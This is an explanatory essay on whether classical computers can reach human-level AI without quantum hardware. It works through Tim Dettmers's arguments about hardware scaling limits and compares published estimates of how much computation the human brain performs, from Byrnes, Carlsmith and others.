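# Whether classical computers can outcompete humans without quantum hardware, and what limits scaling sets

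## What the question asks

All artificial intelligence systems in use today run on classical computers, conventional machines whose memory holds definite bits. Whether such machines can ever outperform people at all or nearly all kinds of work is an open question. Some researchers hold that classical computers will not match the full range of human abilities for a very long time, if ever, and that only quantum computers, which use quantum effects to compute, could change this. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, gave the best-developed version of this view in writings from 2015, 2020 and 2025.

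The dispute depends on what "cannot" and "outcompete humans" mean, and people use both expressions loosely. "Cannot" may mean that no program exists, that every program takes too many steps, or only that the steps cost too much. "Outcompete humans" may or may not include physical work such as washing dishes. A person can accept the sceptical view on one reading and reject it on another, so both expressions are defined below, after a short description of the machines.

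### Classical computers and the models that run on them

A classical computer stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1, and changes them step by step according to a program. In 1936, before such computers existed, Alan Turing described a mathematical model of one, an imaginary machine with a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. He also showed that one such machine can run the program of any other, which is why the same computer can be used for many different problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* calls this the most fundamental insight into computation. It also means that a faster chip runs programs sooner but doesn't let a computer solve any problem it couldn't already solve with enough memory and time.

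The most important chips for AI are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed them to draw images, which requires repeating the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks require the same kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes in which each connection has a strength, or weight. These weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

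Training sets the model's parameters. The model makes a guess about an example, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones, and they produce an answer one token at a time. Computing power matters at both stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent ones have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing during inference.

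The unit for all this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. To handle one token, a language model of the simplest design does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or about two FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and 2 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of a thousand tokens. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token, because the algorithm must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. Training on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 190 years for that, and 20,000 such chips would need three and a half days, if every chip ran at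 its peak speed the whole time. Real chips fall well short of this, partly because moving numbers from memory and between chips takes time.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit can be in a state that corresponds to 0, a state that corresponds to 1, or a combination of the two, called a superposition. In a superposition, 0 and 1 each have an amplitude, a number that, unlike a probability, can be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the chance of each is the squared size of its amplitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006) cites a proof that no more than one bit can be retrieved from a qubit, even though its amplitudes can take infinitely many values.

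In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that someone who measures an equal superposition of all possible answers sees one of them at random, and could have picked a random answer without a quantum computer. Popular accounts often overlook this and claim that because a qubit is 0 and 1 at the same time, a quantum computer can try every possible answer at once and then read off the best one.

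Quantum computers get their advantage from interference, which a single qubit can demonstrate. Suppose the qubit starts at 0 and the machine applies a Hadamard gate, which gives the outcomes 0 and 1 an amplitude of 1/√2 each. Measuring the qubit now would give either outcome with probability one half, the square of 1/√2. If the machine instead applies the gate again before any measurement, two routes lead to each outcome. The routes to 1 contribute +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The routes to 0 contribute +1/2 each, which add up to 1, so the qubit is certain to read 0, whereas a fair coin tossed a second time would still land on either side with equal probability.

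A quantum algorithm arranges many such cancellations, so that the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to the right one reinforce each other. The designer has to do this without knowing the right answer, and so far people know how to do it only for problems with a suitable mathematical structure. The best-known example is splitting a large number into its prime factors, for which Peter Shor found a quantum method in 1994. Aaronson writes that most experts expect a modest gain at best for many other important problems. The hardware is also delicate. Stray electric fields or warm objects nearby can turn qubits into ordinary bits before the calculation is over, and the only known remedy is to encode each reliable qubit in dozens or even thousands of physical ones.

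### What "cannot" can mean

In its strongest sense, "a classical computer cannot do this" means that no program could ever do it, on any machine, in any amount of time. Computability theory studies this limit. Turing's example is the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Anyone with a general solution could build a machine, D, that stops on exactly those programs that run forever when given their own text as input. When D is given its own text, it must either stop or run forever. If D stops, then it is one of the programs that run forever on their own text, so it does not stop. If D runs forever, then it is one of the programs on which it should stop. Both cases are contradictory, so neither D nor the general solution can exist.

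Particular cases can be hard for people too. It is easy to write a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether such a program would ever stop. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which showed that it would not.

A problem can also be impractical to solve because the program that solves it needs too many steps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Both tasks are finite, but only the first is feasible. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Factoring the product back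 into primes takes far longer by every known classical method, and the fastest needs roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps. Most of the encryption on the internet depends on this difference. Blind search takes even longer. A computer that tried all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits, to see whether any of them encoded a proof of some theorem, would not finish before the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation.

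Most such limits are conjectures. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers, or that quantum computers are superior in general. Growth rates also describe what happens as problems get larger without end, while people at work face problems of limited size. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as exponential and so inefficient, yet Aaronson notes that it would be much faster in practice than an "efficient" one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the theory's aim as finding methods that work on every instance anyone might practically care about, but people at work often settle for a decent answer when the best one is too much trouble. So even a proof that some problem is hard in general would not show that a machine must do worse at it than a person.

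Physical resources also set a limit. A program may exist and need a feasible number of steps, but those steps may take more energy, time or money than anyone can supply. The training run above would take far too long on one chip but only days on 20,000. This limit depends on chips, power stations and budgets rather than on a theorem, so it changes when they do. Dettmers argues mainly from limits of this kind.

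Computational complexity is easy to confuse with the physical resources a computation needs, because a device can reduce the number of steps by using more matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a DNA computing scheme, which its inventors presented as a way to solve certain very hard search problems in a reasonable number of steps. The number of molecules it needed grew exponentially with the size of the problem, so large problems would have required an impossible amount of matter.

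A classical computer can simulate any quantum computer by storing all the amplitudes and updating them at every step. There are 2ⁿ amplitudes for n qubits, which is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 qubits and more numbers than the visible universe has atoms for 300. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 10* describes a method, due to the physicist Richard Feynman, that uses much less memory by adding up the contributions one path at a time, but it still takes exponential time. Since the simulation eventually gives the same result, a quantum computer cannot compute any function that a classical computer cannot. Neither can solve the halting problem, for example. If some human ability were beyond every program, a quantum computer would not provide it.

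A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps needed for some problems, and perhaps the physical resources too, but only for large enough inputs. On small inputs, as the Quanta Magazine column explains, it is slower and more expensive than a classical computer. So a person who says that human-level AI needs quantum hardware is making two claims, the second of which does not follow from the first: that some part of what people do takes too many steps or resources on classical machines, and that this part has a structure a quantum algorithm can exploit.

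### What counts as outcompeting people

Public predictions tend not to specify the tasks at which computers would outcompete humans. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that by 2026 or 2027 there would be systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That phrase leaves unclear whether physical work such as plumbing is included. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts his prediction with the average expert's slower timeline.

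On the most lenient reading, a system outcompetes humans if it does better than people on average at cognitive work, roughly the work a person can do at a screen, even if it occasionally makes a gross error. A stricter reading also requires that it make no mistakes a competent person would avoid, while a broader one covers everything people do, including physical work.

Whether a computer has outcompeted humans depends on which tasks count and whether it is judged on average performance or on avoidable mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a commentary on the expert report of the same name, lists gold-medal performance in olympiad mathematics among the advances it documents. A language system that good at mathematics might be equally good at other desk work, but occasionally miscount the guests for a dinner and be unable to clear the table because it has no arms.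 It would already have outcompeted people on average performance in cognitive work, but not if it also had to avoid mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make. If physical work counted, it would barely have begun to compete.

The miscounting is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, describes the abilities of current systems as jagged, meaning that they excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. It also lists language systems and robotics systems as separate types of AI. Success with one is weak evidence about the other, so more computing might fix the miscounting without improving the arms.

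Forecasters have had to define what they are predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050. Respondents to an earlier survey, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That date is twenty years earlier, even though requiring every task is in one respect a harder standard. Much of the gap probably reflects differences in who answered.

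The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades, even within a single survey. AI Impacts, a research group that polls published AI researchers, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. Both definitions include physical work and, through the word "cheaply", physical costs, so a machine that did everything at a thousand times the human wage would not qualify. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, researchers answering in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098, although the two should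 arrive at about the same time because an occupation consists of tasks.

The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the difference is so large, though they think the definitions and the way of asking may account for part of it. About one in ten of the people they invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable respondents, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. These flaws in the sample could bias either date, but they can hardly explain a gap of 56 years between two answers from the same survey.

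## The argument that classical computers will fall short

Tim Dettmers studies how to run large neural networks on less hardware. The notes to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), an episode in which he debated the subject, give his posts as assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. He set out his case in an essay of July 2015, a forum comment of 2020 and an essay of December 2025. The first essay predicted a delay of decades, the comment called human-level AI impossible on classical computers, and the second essay said that it would not happen. None of the three texts contains the whole argument, and he never wrote it as a list of steps. Assembled from all three, it goes like this:

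1. Intelligence depends mainly on how much computing a system can do.
2. The human brain does far more computing than classical machines, and no clever method will let a machine match it with much less.
3. Chips are close to their physical limits and will not get much better.
4. Larger clusters of chips cannot make up the difference, because they lose efficiency as they grow.
5. Each further improvement of the same size costs a multiple of the one before, so money cannot make up the difference for long.
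6. Human-level AI must also do physical work, and the data for learning such work cost too much to collect.
7. Classical computers will therefore stall before they can do everything people can do.

The comparison with the brain dominates the 2015 essay. The rule about exponential costs and the point about physical data belong to 2025.

### The brain as the target

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, responded to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict that computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and that human-level AI would follow by 2030. Dettmers also estimated how fast the brain computes and when machines would catch up, but he thought Kurzweil's figures for both the brain and the growth of computing were out of date.

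His own estimate for the brain was about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he called a lower bound because it left out most of the chemistry inside neurons. He compared the brain with Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that then led the world ranking. The benchmark used for that ranking requires little communication between processors, so he chose one that requires more, as real programs do. Tianhe-2 reached only 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on it. By these figures, the brain was almost two million times faster, a gap of 21 doublings.

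When machines would close this gap depends on how long a doubling takes. Dettmers gives 2037 for Moore's law, the trend towards ever more transistors on a chip, although that date implies a doubling roughly every year. At 1.8 years per doubling, his figure for the previous six decades, the date is 2053, and at three years it is 2078. He favoured the three-year figure because the capacity of the networks between processors doubled at about that rate, and he expected networks to become the bottleneck. He concludes that dates after 2080 are more realistic, and elsewhere says that an estimate beyond 2100 "might not be too far off".

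He had several reasons to expect slow growth. Memory speed had barely improved, so processors already spent more time fetching numbers than calculating with them. Tianhe-2 used 24 megawatts of power, which cost up to $100,000 a day. A new chip factory cost $9 billion, and that price was rising by 7 to 10 percent a year. By about 2025, he wrote, a transistor would consist of little more than a handful of atoms, and growth might slow after that.

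Dettmers called it "rather arrogant" to reply that better algorithms could do the brain's work with fewer operations, because nobody knows how the brain learns and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve it. He argued that an animal has almost exactly as many neurons as its food can support, so natural selection must have strongly favoured efficient brains. He also objected that someone could prove the claim by building such an algorithm, but nobody could ever disprove it. He did see some truth in an analogy he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that aeroplanes fly well without copying the details of a bird. He agreed that a machine need not copy every detail of the brain, but said that someone then has to identify which details it can do without.

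In 2015, Dettmers predicted a long delay. In November 2017, replying to a reader under the essay, he wrote that AGI would take "at least a century" at the current rate of progress. He called this a lower bound too, and said he personally expected AGI to take much longer.

### "Physically impossible", with a quantum exception

In 2020 Dettmers made a stronger claim than he had in his 2015 essay, as Steven Byrnes pointed out in a 2021 reply to the essay, *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*. Dettmers was commenting on *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), a LessWrong thread where people posted probability distributions for the arrival of human-level AI. He wrote that his opinion had not changed in five years: "I believe that AGI will be physically impossible with classical computers." Fourteen users gave forecasts, by the count in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*,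 and the average of these, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047.

Dettmers used "AGI" to mean human-level intelligence in a system that would respond reasonably, as a competent person would, and not make "silly" mistakes.

He then listed the physical limits. Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms. A given area of chip can shed only so much heat. The lasers that print circuits produce more defects as the circuits shrink. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and fast on-chip memory slows as it gets larger. He wrote that chips would reach all these limits "within a couple of years" and would still be very far short of the brain.

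Buying more chips would not help for long. Chips that train one network together must keep exchanging parameter updates. On a slow network this exchange can take longer than the extra chips save, and Dettmers reported that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. Beyond a certain size, adding chips therefore reduces a cluster's processing power. Some networks suit large clusters better, such as mixtures of experts, which use only part of the model for each token. These would add one or two orders of magnitude.

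He put the overall ceiling at "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" and called anything beyond that wishful thinking. He did not say what units he measured capability in, or whether the two orders included the gain from better-suited networks. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from a hundred to ten thousand times the 2020 level.

The only real possibility he saw was quantum computing. Quantum computers seemed to him to be improving double-exponentially, a trend called Neven's law. In double-exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. A machine improving this way goes from matching its rivals to far exceeding them almost at once, which is why his window is so narrow. He expected quantum computers to overtake classical ones in 2035 and, by 2037, to be more powerful than all earlier classical computers by "an unbelievable amount".

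All this depended on error correction, the encoding that keeps qubits reliable. Dettmers asked whether error correction scales exponentially or sub-exponentially, presumably meaning the resources it needs as the machines grow. If it scales exponentially, as he thought the data at the time suggested, quantum computers would be interesting for chemistry but "useless for AI". The window of 2035 to 2037 opens only if it scales sub-exponentially. Even then, he was unsure that anyone could supply such a machine with data fast enough. Images and video take more data than text, so the result might be excellent language processing without AGI. If quantum computers failed, he expected that AGI would never arrive. At a friend's suggestion, he moved the corresponding probability on his graph to the years after 2100, which the thread's participants also used for "never".

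When another user asked, Dettmers answered that as far as he knew the brain does not use quantum computing, at least not in a way that would help it much. Instead, it packs an enormous amount of computing into a small space and runs on about 20 watts. A silicon copy would overheat, and even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it, since memory chips with just a few extra layers already have so many defects that they are barely profitable. Growing a brain from biological material would require understanding it protein by protein, and he thought our instruments were too large for that. Other kinds of machine might exceed human computing power by different physical means. He granted that these could be "superior in many aspects", but he would not call them AGI.

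### The concession about mistakes

Dettmers narrowed the claim considerably at the end of the 2020 comment. He said that he was "pretty much in line" with the forecast of another participant, Ethan Perez, if models are allowed to make "stupid mistakes" and need only solve problems better than people on average.

Perez forecast when developers would build a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. He gave a 25 percent chance that they would do so between 2024 and 2037, with a median of 2029, by enlarging and combining existing methods. This figure is the product of the chances he gave three stages: three quarters for human-level language, two thirds for adding vision and one half for adding action. He assigned the remaining 75 percent to the possibility that AGI needs fundamental breakthroughs and spread it evenly over the century, leaving 15 percent (at first 5) for after 2100.

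Dettmers called AGI on classical computers impossible but, in the same comment, roughly accepted Perez's forecast that a more error-prone kind of AI was likely within the century. Part of that forecast depends on breakthroughs that could come on any hardware, so Dettmers's agreement applies to classical computers most clearly in the part that relies on existing methods. They also largely agreed about hardware, and Perez said he took his figures for the limits of scaling mostly from conversations with Dettmers. The gap between "never" and "quite possibly by 2029" comes largely from whether a system that beats people on average is allowed to make mistakes that a competent person would not.

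### The same limits without quantum computers

In "Why AGI Will Not Happen", published on 10 December 2025, Dettmers argues from physics and cost. His argument doesn't involve quantum computers, either as an obstacle or as a solution, and he gives no new figure for the brain's computing power.

Dettmers writes that computation consists of bringing pieces of information together and then combining them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information, but the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. This effect can be seen in a processor's caches, small memories that keep data close at hand. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because the data travel farther. According to Dettmers, a manufacturer could easily make a chip capable of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with numbers quickly enough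 to make it useful. He also considers the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, "close to physically optimal", which would leave little to gain from a better design.

By his account, GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then manufacturers have added one-time improvements, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and shorter number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He believes these are now used up, and that further changes will gain speed only by giving up memory, or the reverse. Better ways of connecting chips within racks and data centres still matter, but he expects those to run out too, "maybe 2026, maybe 2027".

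Dettmers combines this with a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each equal step of improvement takes twice the resources of the last. The tenth step then takes 512 times as much as the first. If chips also become twice as cheap between steps, each step costs the same, and he says something like this happened in AI for years. Once chips stop improving, each step costs twice as much as the last. He accepts scaling laws and expects larger models to be better, but he thinks the next steps will soon be physically infeasible: "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Counted from the essay's date, that means until about the end of 2026 or 2027.

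He thinks the same rule applies to new ideas, because most ideas in a mature field refine earlier ones and so add little. He uses this to argue against the prospect of superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people. Such a system, like people, would need more and more resources for each improvement.

Dettmers also shifted the emphasis of his definition of AGI, from the absence of silly mistakes in 2020 to physical work in 2025. He calls physical work the largest economic sector and writes that "True AGI" would have to do everything people do, including physical tasks. He complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave such tasks out of their definitions and ignore the resources a system needs. He argues that robots improve with data much as language models do, but that data from the physical world are too expensive to collect and the world is too complex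 in detail. He adds that factories already have specialised machines, and that many remaining tasks, such as unloading a dishwasher, are not worth automating.

He still thinks AI is useful, and he expects it to spread everywhere, as computers and the internet did. A month later he published a guide urging readers to automate their own work with AI agents. In the podcast debate that January, he again based his argument on the resources needed to move data. His opponent was Dan Fu, a computer scientist who thinks developers still leave much of the performance of existing chips unused.

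### What the conclusion depends on

The argument of 2015 and 2020 compares how far classical computers are from the brain's computing power with how much they can still grow. They fall short if the distance is greater than the remaining growth. The argument can therefore still hold if the estimate for the brain is wrong, provided the error is not too large. The margin in 2020 is hard to judge because Dettmers did not restate the distance. One reader of Byrnes's reply pointed out in 2021 that computers of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s already existed, which would leave three orders of magnitude to go. Machines would then stay below the brain if growth stopped after two more orders, but not if it continued for four. Dettmers would object to the starting figure, since he holds that neural networks run far below a supercomputer's headline speed.

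The argument requires limits on both chips and clusters. If chips stopped improving but clusters could grow without losing efficiency, developers could buy more chips for as long as they had the money and electricity. If clusters had a maximum size but chips kept improving, a cluster of that size would keep getting faster.

The comparison also rests on the assumption that a machine needs roughly as much computing as the brain. If some method reached human ability with a millionth of that computing, the conclusion would not follow, even if the estimate for the brain were correct and the limits on hardware were real. Dettmers defended this assumption in 2015 by appealing to evolution. His 2025 claim that the transformer is nearly optimal serves a similar purpose, but it shows at most that a better design would gain little, not how much computing human ability requires.

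This matters because the 2025 essay sets no target to compare progress with. Exponential costs and stagnant chips imply that progress will slow, but not that it will slow before reaching the human level. A machine could surpass people at most desk work and then stall. To conclude from a slowdown that "AGI will not happen", Dettmers needs either the older claim about the brain or the requirement that AGI do physical work. If AGI must do physical work, the price of physical data could be enough to block it even if every claim about chips were wrong. The premise about physical data doesn't affect the answer for a reader who asks only about work at a screen.

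Dettmers's case against classical computers does not depend on the quantum forecast, which was an exception to the conclusion. The case would be just as strong if quantum computers turned out to be useless for AI.

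## How much computation the human brain performs

Dettmers estimates that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, while other published estimates go as low as 10¹². No instrument can measure this quantity, so each estimate depends on which brain processes people count as computing and how much arithmetic they think each one needs. These choices vary widely.

Estimates of the brain's computation start from the same basic picture. A neuron receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites. If the voltage in its cell body rises far enough, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's endings meet the dendrites of other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of the change depends on the strength of the synapse. Learning changes these strengths, and the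 weights of an artificial neural network are a simplified imitation of them.

### Dettmers's estimate, factor by factor

Byrnes, in his 2021 reply, lays out the calculation behind Dettmers's figure like this:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

- 8.6 × 10¹⁰ is the number of neurons in an adult brain.
- 200 is the number of times per second that each neuron's calculation runs. The essay mentions 200 as an average firing rate, but Byrnes reads it as a number of time steps, each 5 milliseconds long.
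- 10,000 is the number of synapses on a typical neuron. The 5 beside it is the number of recent time steps whose input still matters, since charged particles linger in the cell for a while.
- 5 × 50 is the number of dendritic branches, five on each of 50 dendrites. The last 5 again stands for recent time steps.

Dettmers multiplies the two brackets because he models a neuron as a convolution, an operation common in image-recognition networks. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers, the filter, across an input. At each position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the results, so the direct method requires a number of operations equal to the size of the input times the size of the filter. In his model, the synapses over five time steps are the input and the branches over five time steps are the filter. Each neuron therefore needs 50,000 × 1,250, or 62.5 million, operations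 200 times a second.

Dettmers had a biological reason for including the branches. A dendrite can produce its own spike, which strengthens the signals in neighbouring branches, and researchers collected the data showing that these dendritic spikes matter for processing information only around 2013. Older estimates such as Kurzweil's left them out. But Dettmers also describes a way to model the flow of charge that takes much less computation, by solving its equations approximately, and says it is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He rejects it because a network generally cannot learn its parameters that way. So the large product comes partly from his view of how to build a system that learns, as well as from facts about neurons.

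The factor of five time steps comes from psychology. People need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, and Dettmers picked 5. If the factor of 200 also counts time steps, as Byrnes thinks, five of them last only 25 milliseconds, so the two factors assume time steps of different lengths.

The typical neuron is also a poor average. The essay counts 50 billion of the 86 billion neurons as granule cells in the cerebellum, each with four dendrites and about 15 inputs. The same multiplication gives only 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for all the granule cells. The cerebellum also has about 100 million Purkinje cells, each with some 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, which add 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A more careful count therefore gives a similar total, but about half of it would come from Purkinje cells, which are one neuron in 860, and only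 because the method multiplies synapses by dendrites.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes accepts the number of neurons and the 200 steps per second. He has seen a lower count of 2,000 to 3,000 synapses per neuron but does not dispute the figure of 10,000. He objects to multiplying these numbers together, and his argument has three steps.

Byrnes first questions multiplying synapses by branches, which implies a separate calculation for every pair, such as synapse 49 with branch 12, although most synapses are not on most branches. He expects each branch to combine the signals from its own synapses, so that only the combined result affects the rest of the cell. The operations for synapses and branches are then added instead of multiplied, so a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches needs about 10,250 operations per step, about 240 times fewer than the 2.5 million that multiplying gives.

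Dettmers's two factors of 5 for history imply a new calculation for every combination of a synapse's past state and a branch's past state. Byrnes would instead keep a few running variables for each neuron and update them at every step, as a bank updates a balance without re-adding past payments, which removes a factor of about 25.

Finally, at any given moment, most synapses have not received a spike for hundreds of milliseconds. If these silent synapses need no computation, the total falls by roughly another factor of ten. These reductions multiply to about 60,000, which Byrnes rounds to "50,000×".

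Dividing Dettmers's figure by 50,000 gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Byrnes asks readers not to call this his estimate, because he was only arguing against Dettmers's figure. He had no figure of his own and deferred to Joseph Carlsmith's report, described below. In a note added in December 2025, he said that he no longer endorsed many details of the first part of his post, which he wrote when he was new to neuroscience, but that he was more confident than ever in his criticism of the 10²¹ figure.

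Dettmers could answer that his figure is still too low because it omits signals travelling back from the cell body into the dendrites, glia (the brain's other main type of cell), and the proteins and genes that change how a neuron behaves. Byrnes replies that a complicated mechanism may do something simple. Neurons produce rhythms with circuits that have baffled generations of neuroscientists, yet a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code, a sine function. A transistor is also enormously complicated when physicists model it in full, but only a tiny part of that complexity is useful for computing. Byrnes presents this as intuition and not a rigorous argument, and it doesn't show that any particular mechanism could be replaced with little computation. But it does show that a list of omitted mechanisms doesn't justify raising the estimate by orders of magnitude without some account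 of what each one does.

### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computation came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises this work, for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software, and compared four methods of estimating this.

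| Method | Resulting FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Count the brain's mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Apply physical limits to the brain's energy use | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Compare communication speeds | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith most trusts the estimate based on the brain's mechanisms. A process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, so a model can omit any chemistry that leaves those signals unchanged. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike, which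 gives the range in the table. Determining whether each neuron fires requires about as much computation again, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. He thinks that learning plausibly fits within the same range, and that other kinds of signalling add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

Carlsmith's firing rates are far below 200 per second. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the full version of his report, cites Lennie's 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. This rules out 200 as an average firing rate, but a simulation could still use 200 time steps per second. Many simulations update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, they would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each of which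 may take several FLOP. Carlsmith's range therefore depends on the same assumption as Byrnes's last step, that silent synapses need no computation.

Another way to estimate the brain's computation without counting mechanisms is to scale up from a part whose job a computer can already do. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec judged that 10⁹ calculations per second could match the edge and motion detection done by the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. The retina does more than that, and neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling either figure up to the whole brain gives a wide range, because the brain is somewhere between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started from a network that classifies ten images a second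 with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then had to guess what share of the cortex does a comparable job and how much worse than people the network is, and he calls these guesses "very made-up".

The energy method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal machine running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ with 8-bit numbers and about 10¹⁹ with present designs for multiplying circuits. Dettmers's "lower bound" would thus make the brain equal to a perfect 8-bit computer running on the same power. The bound could still be correct, because the brain need not do anything resembling a FLOP and a computation can in theory erase very few bits. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the computation actually required is far below these limits.

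The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures this in traversed edges per second, the rate at which a computer follows the connections in a large random network. It counts each signal crossing a synapse as one traversal and estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ traversals per second. Supercomputers that move information that fast perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computer scientist Paul Christiano made a looser comparison, which put the brain's communication at or below that of a single V100, a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

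Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He trained as a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts he happened to interview may lean towards low figures. Still, most of his estimates are lower than Dettmers's by a factor of thousands or more.

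### How complicated one neuron is

The best support for a figure near 10²¹ comes from attempts to imitate single neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. In the version Open Philanthropy lists, the network had seven layers with 128 channels each. If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the total could come to about 10²¹ FLOP/s, by a completely different method from Dettmers's. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) restates the group's finding that a neuron with NMDA receptors needs a network with five hidden layers, while one without them needs a single layer. NMDA receptors respond strongly when several inputs arrive together.

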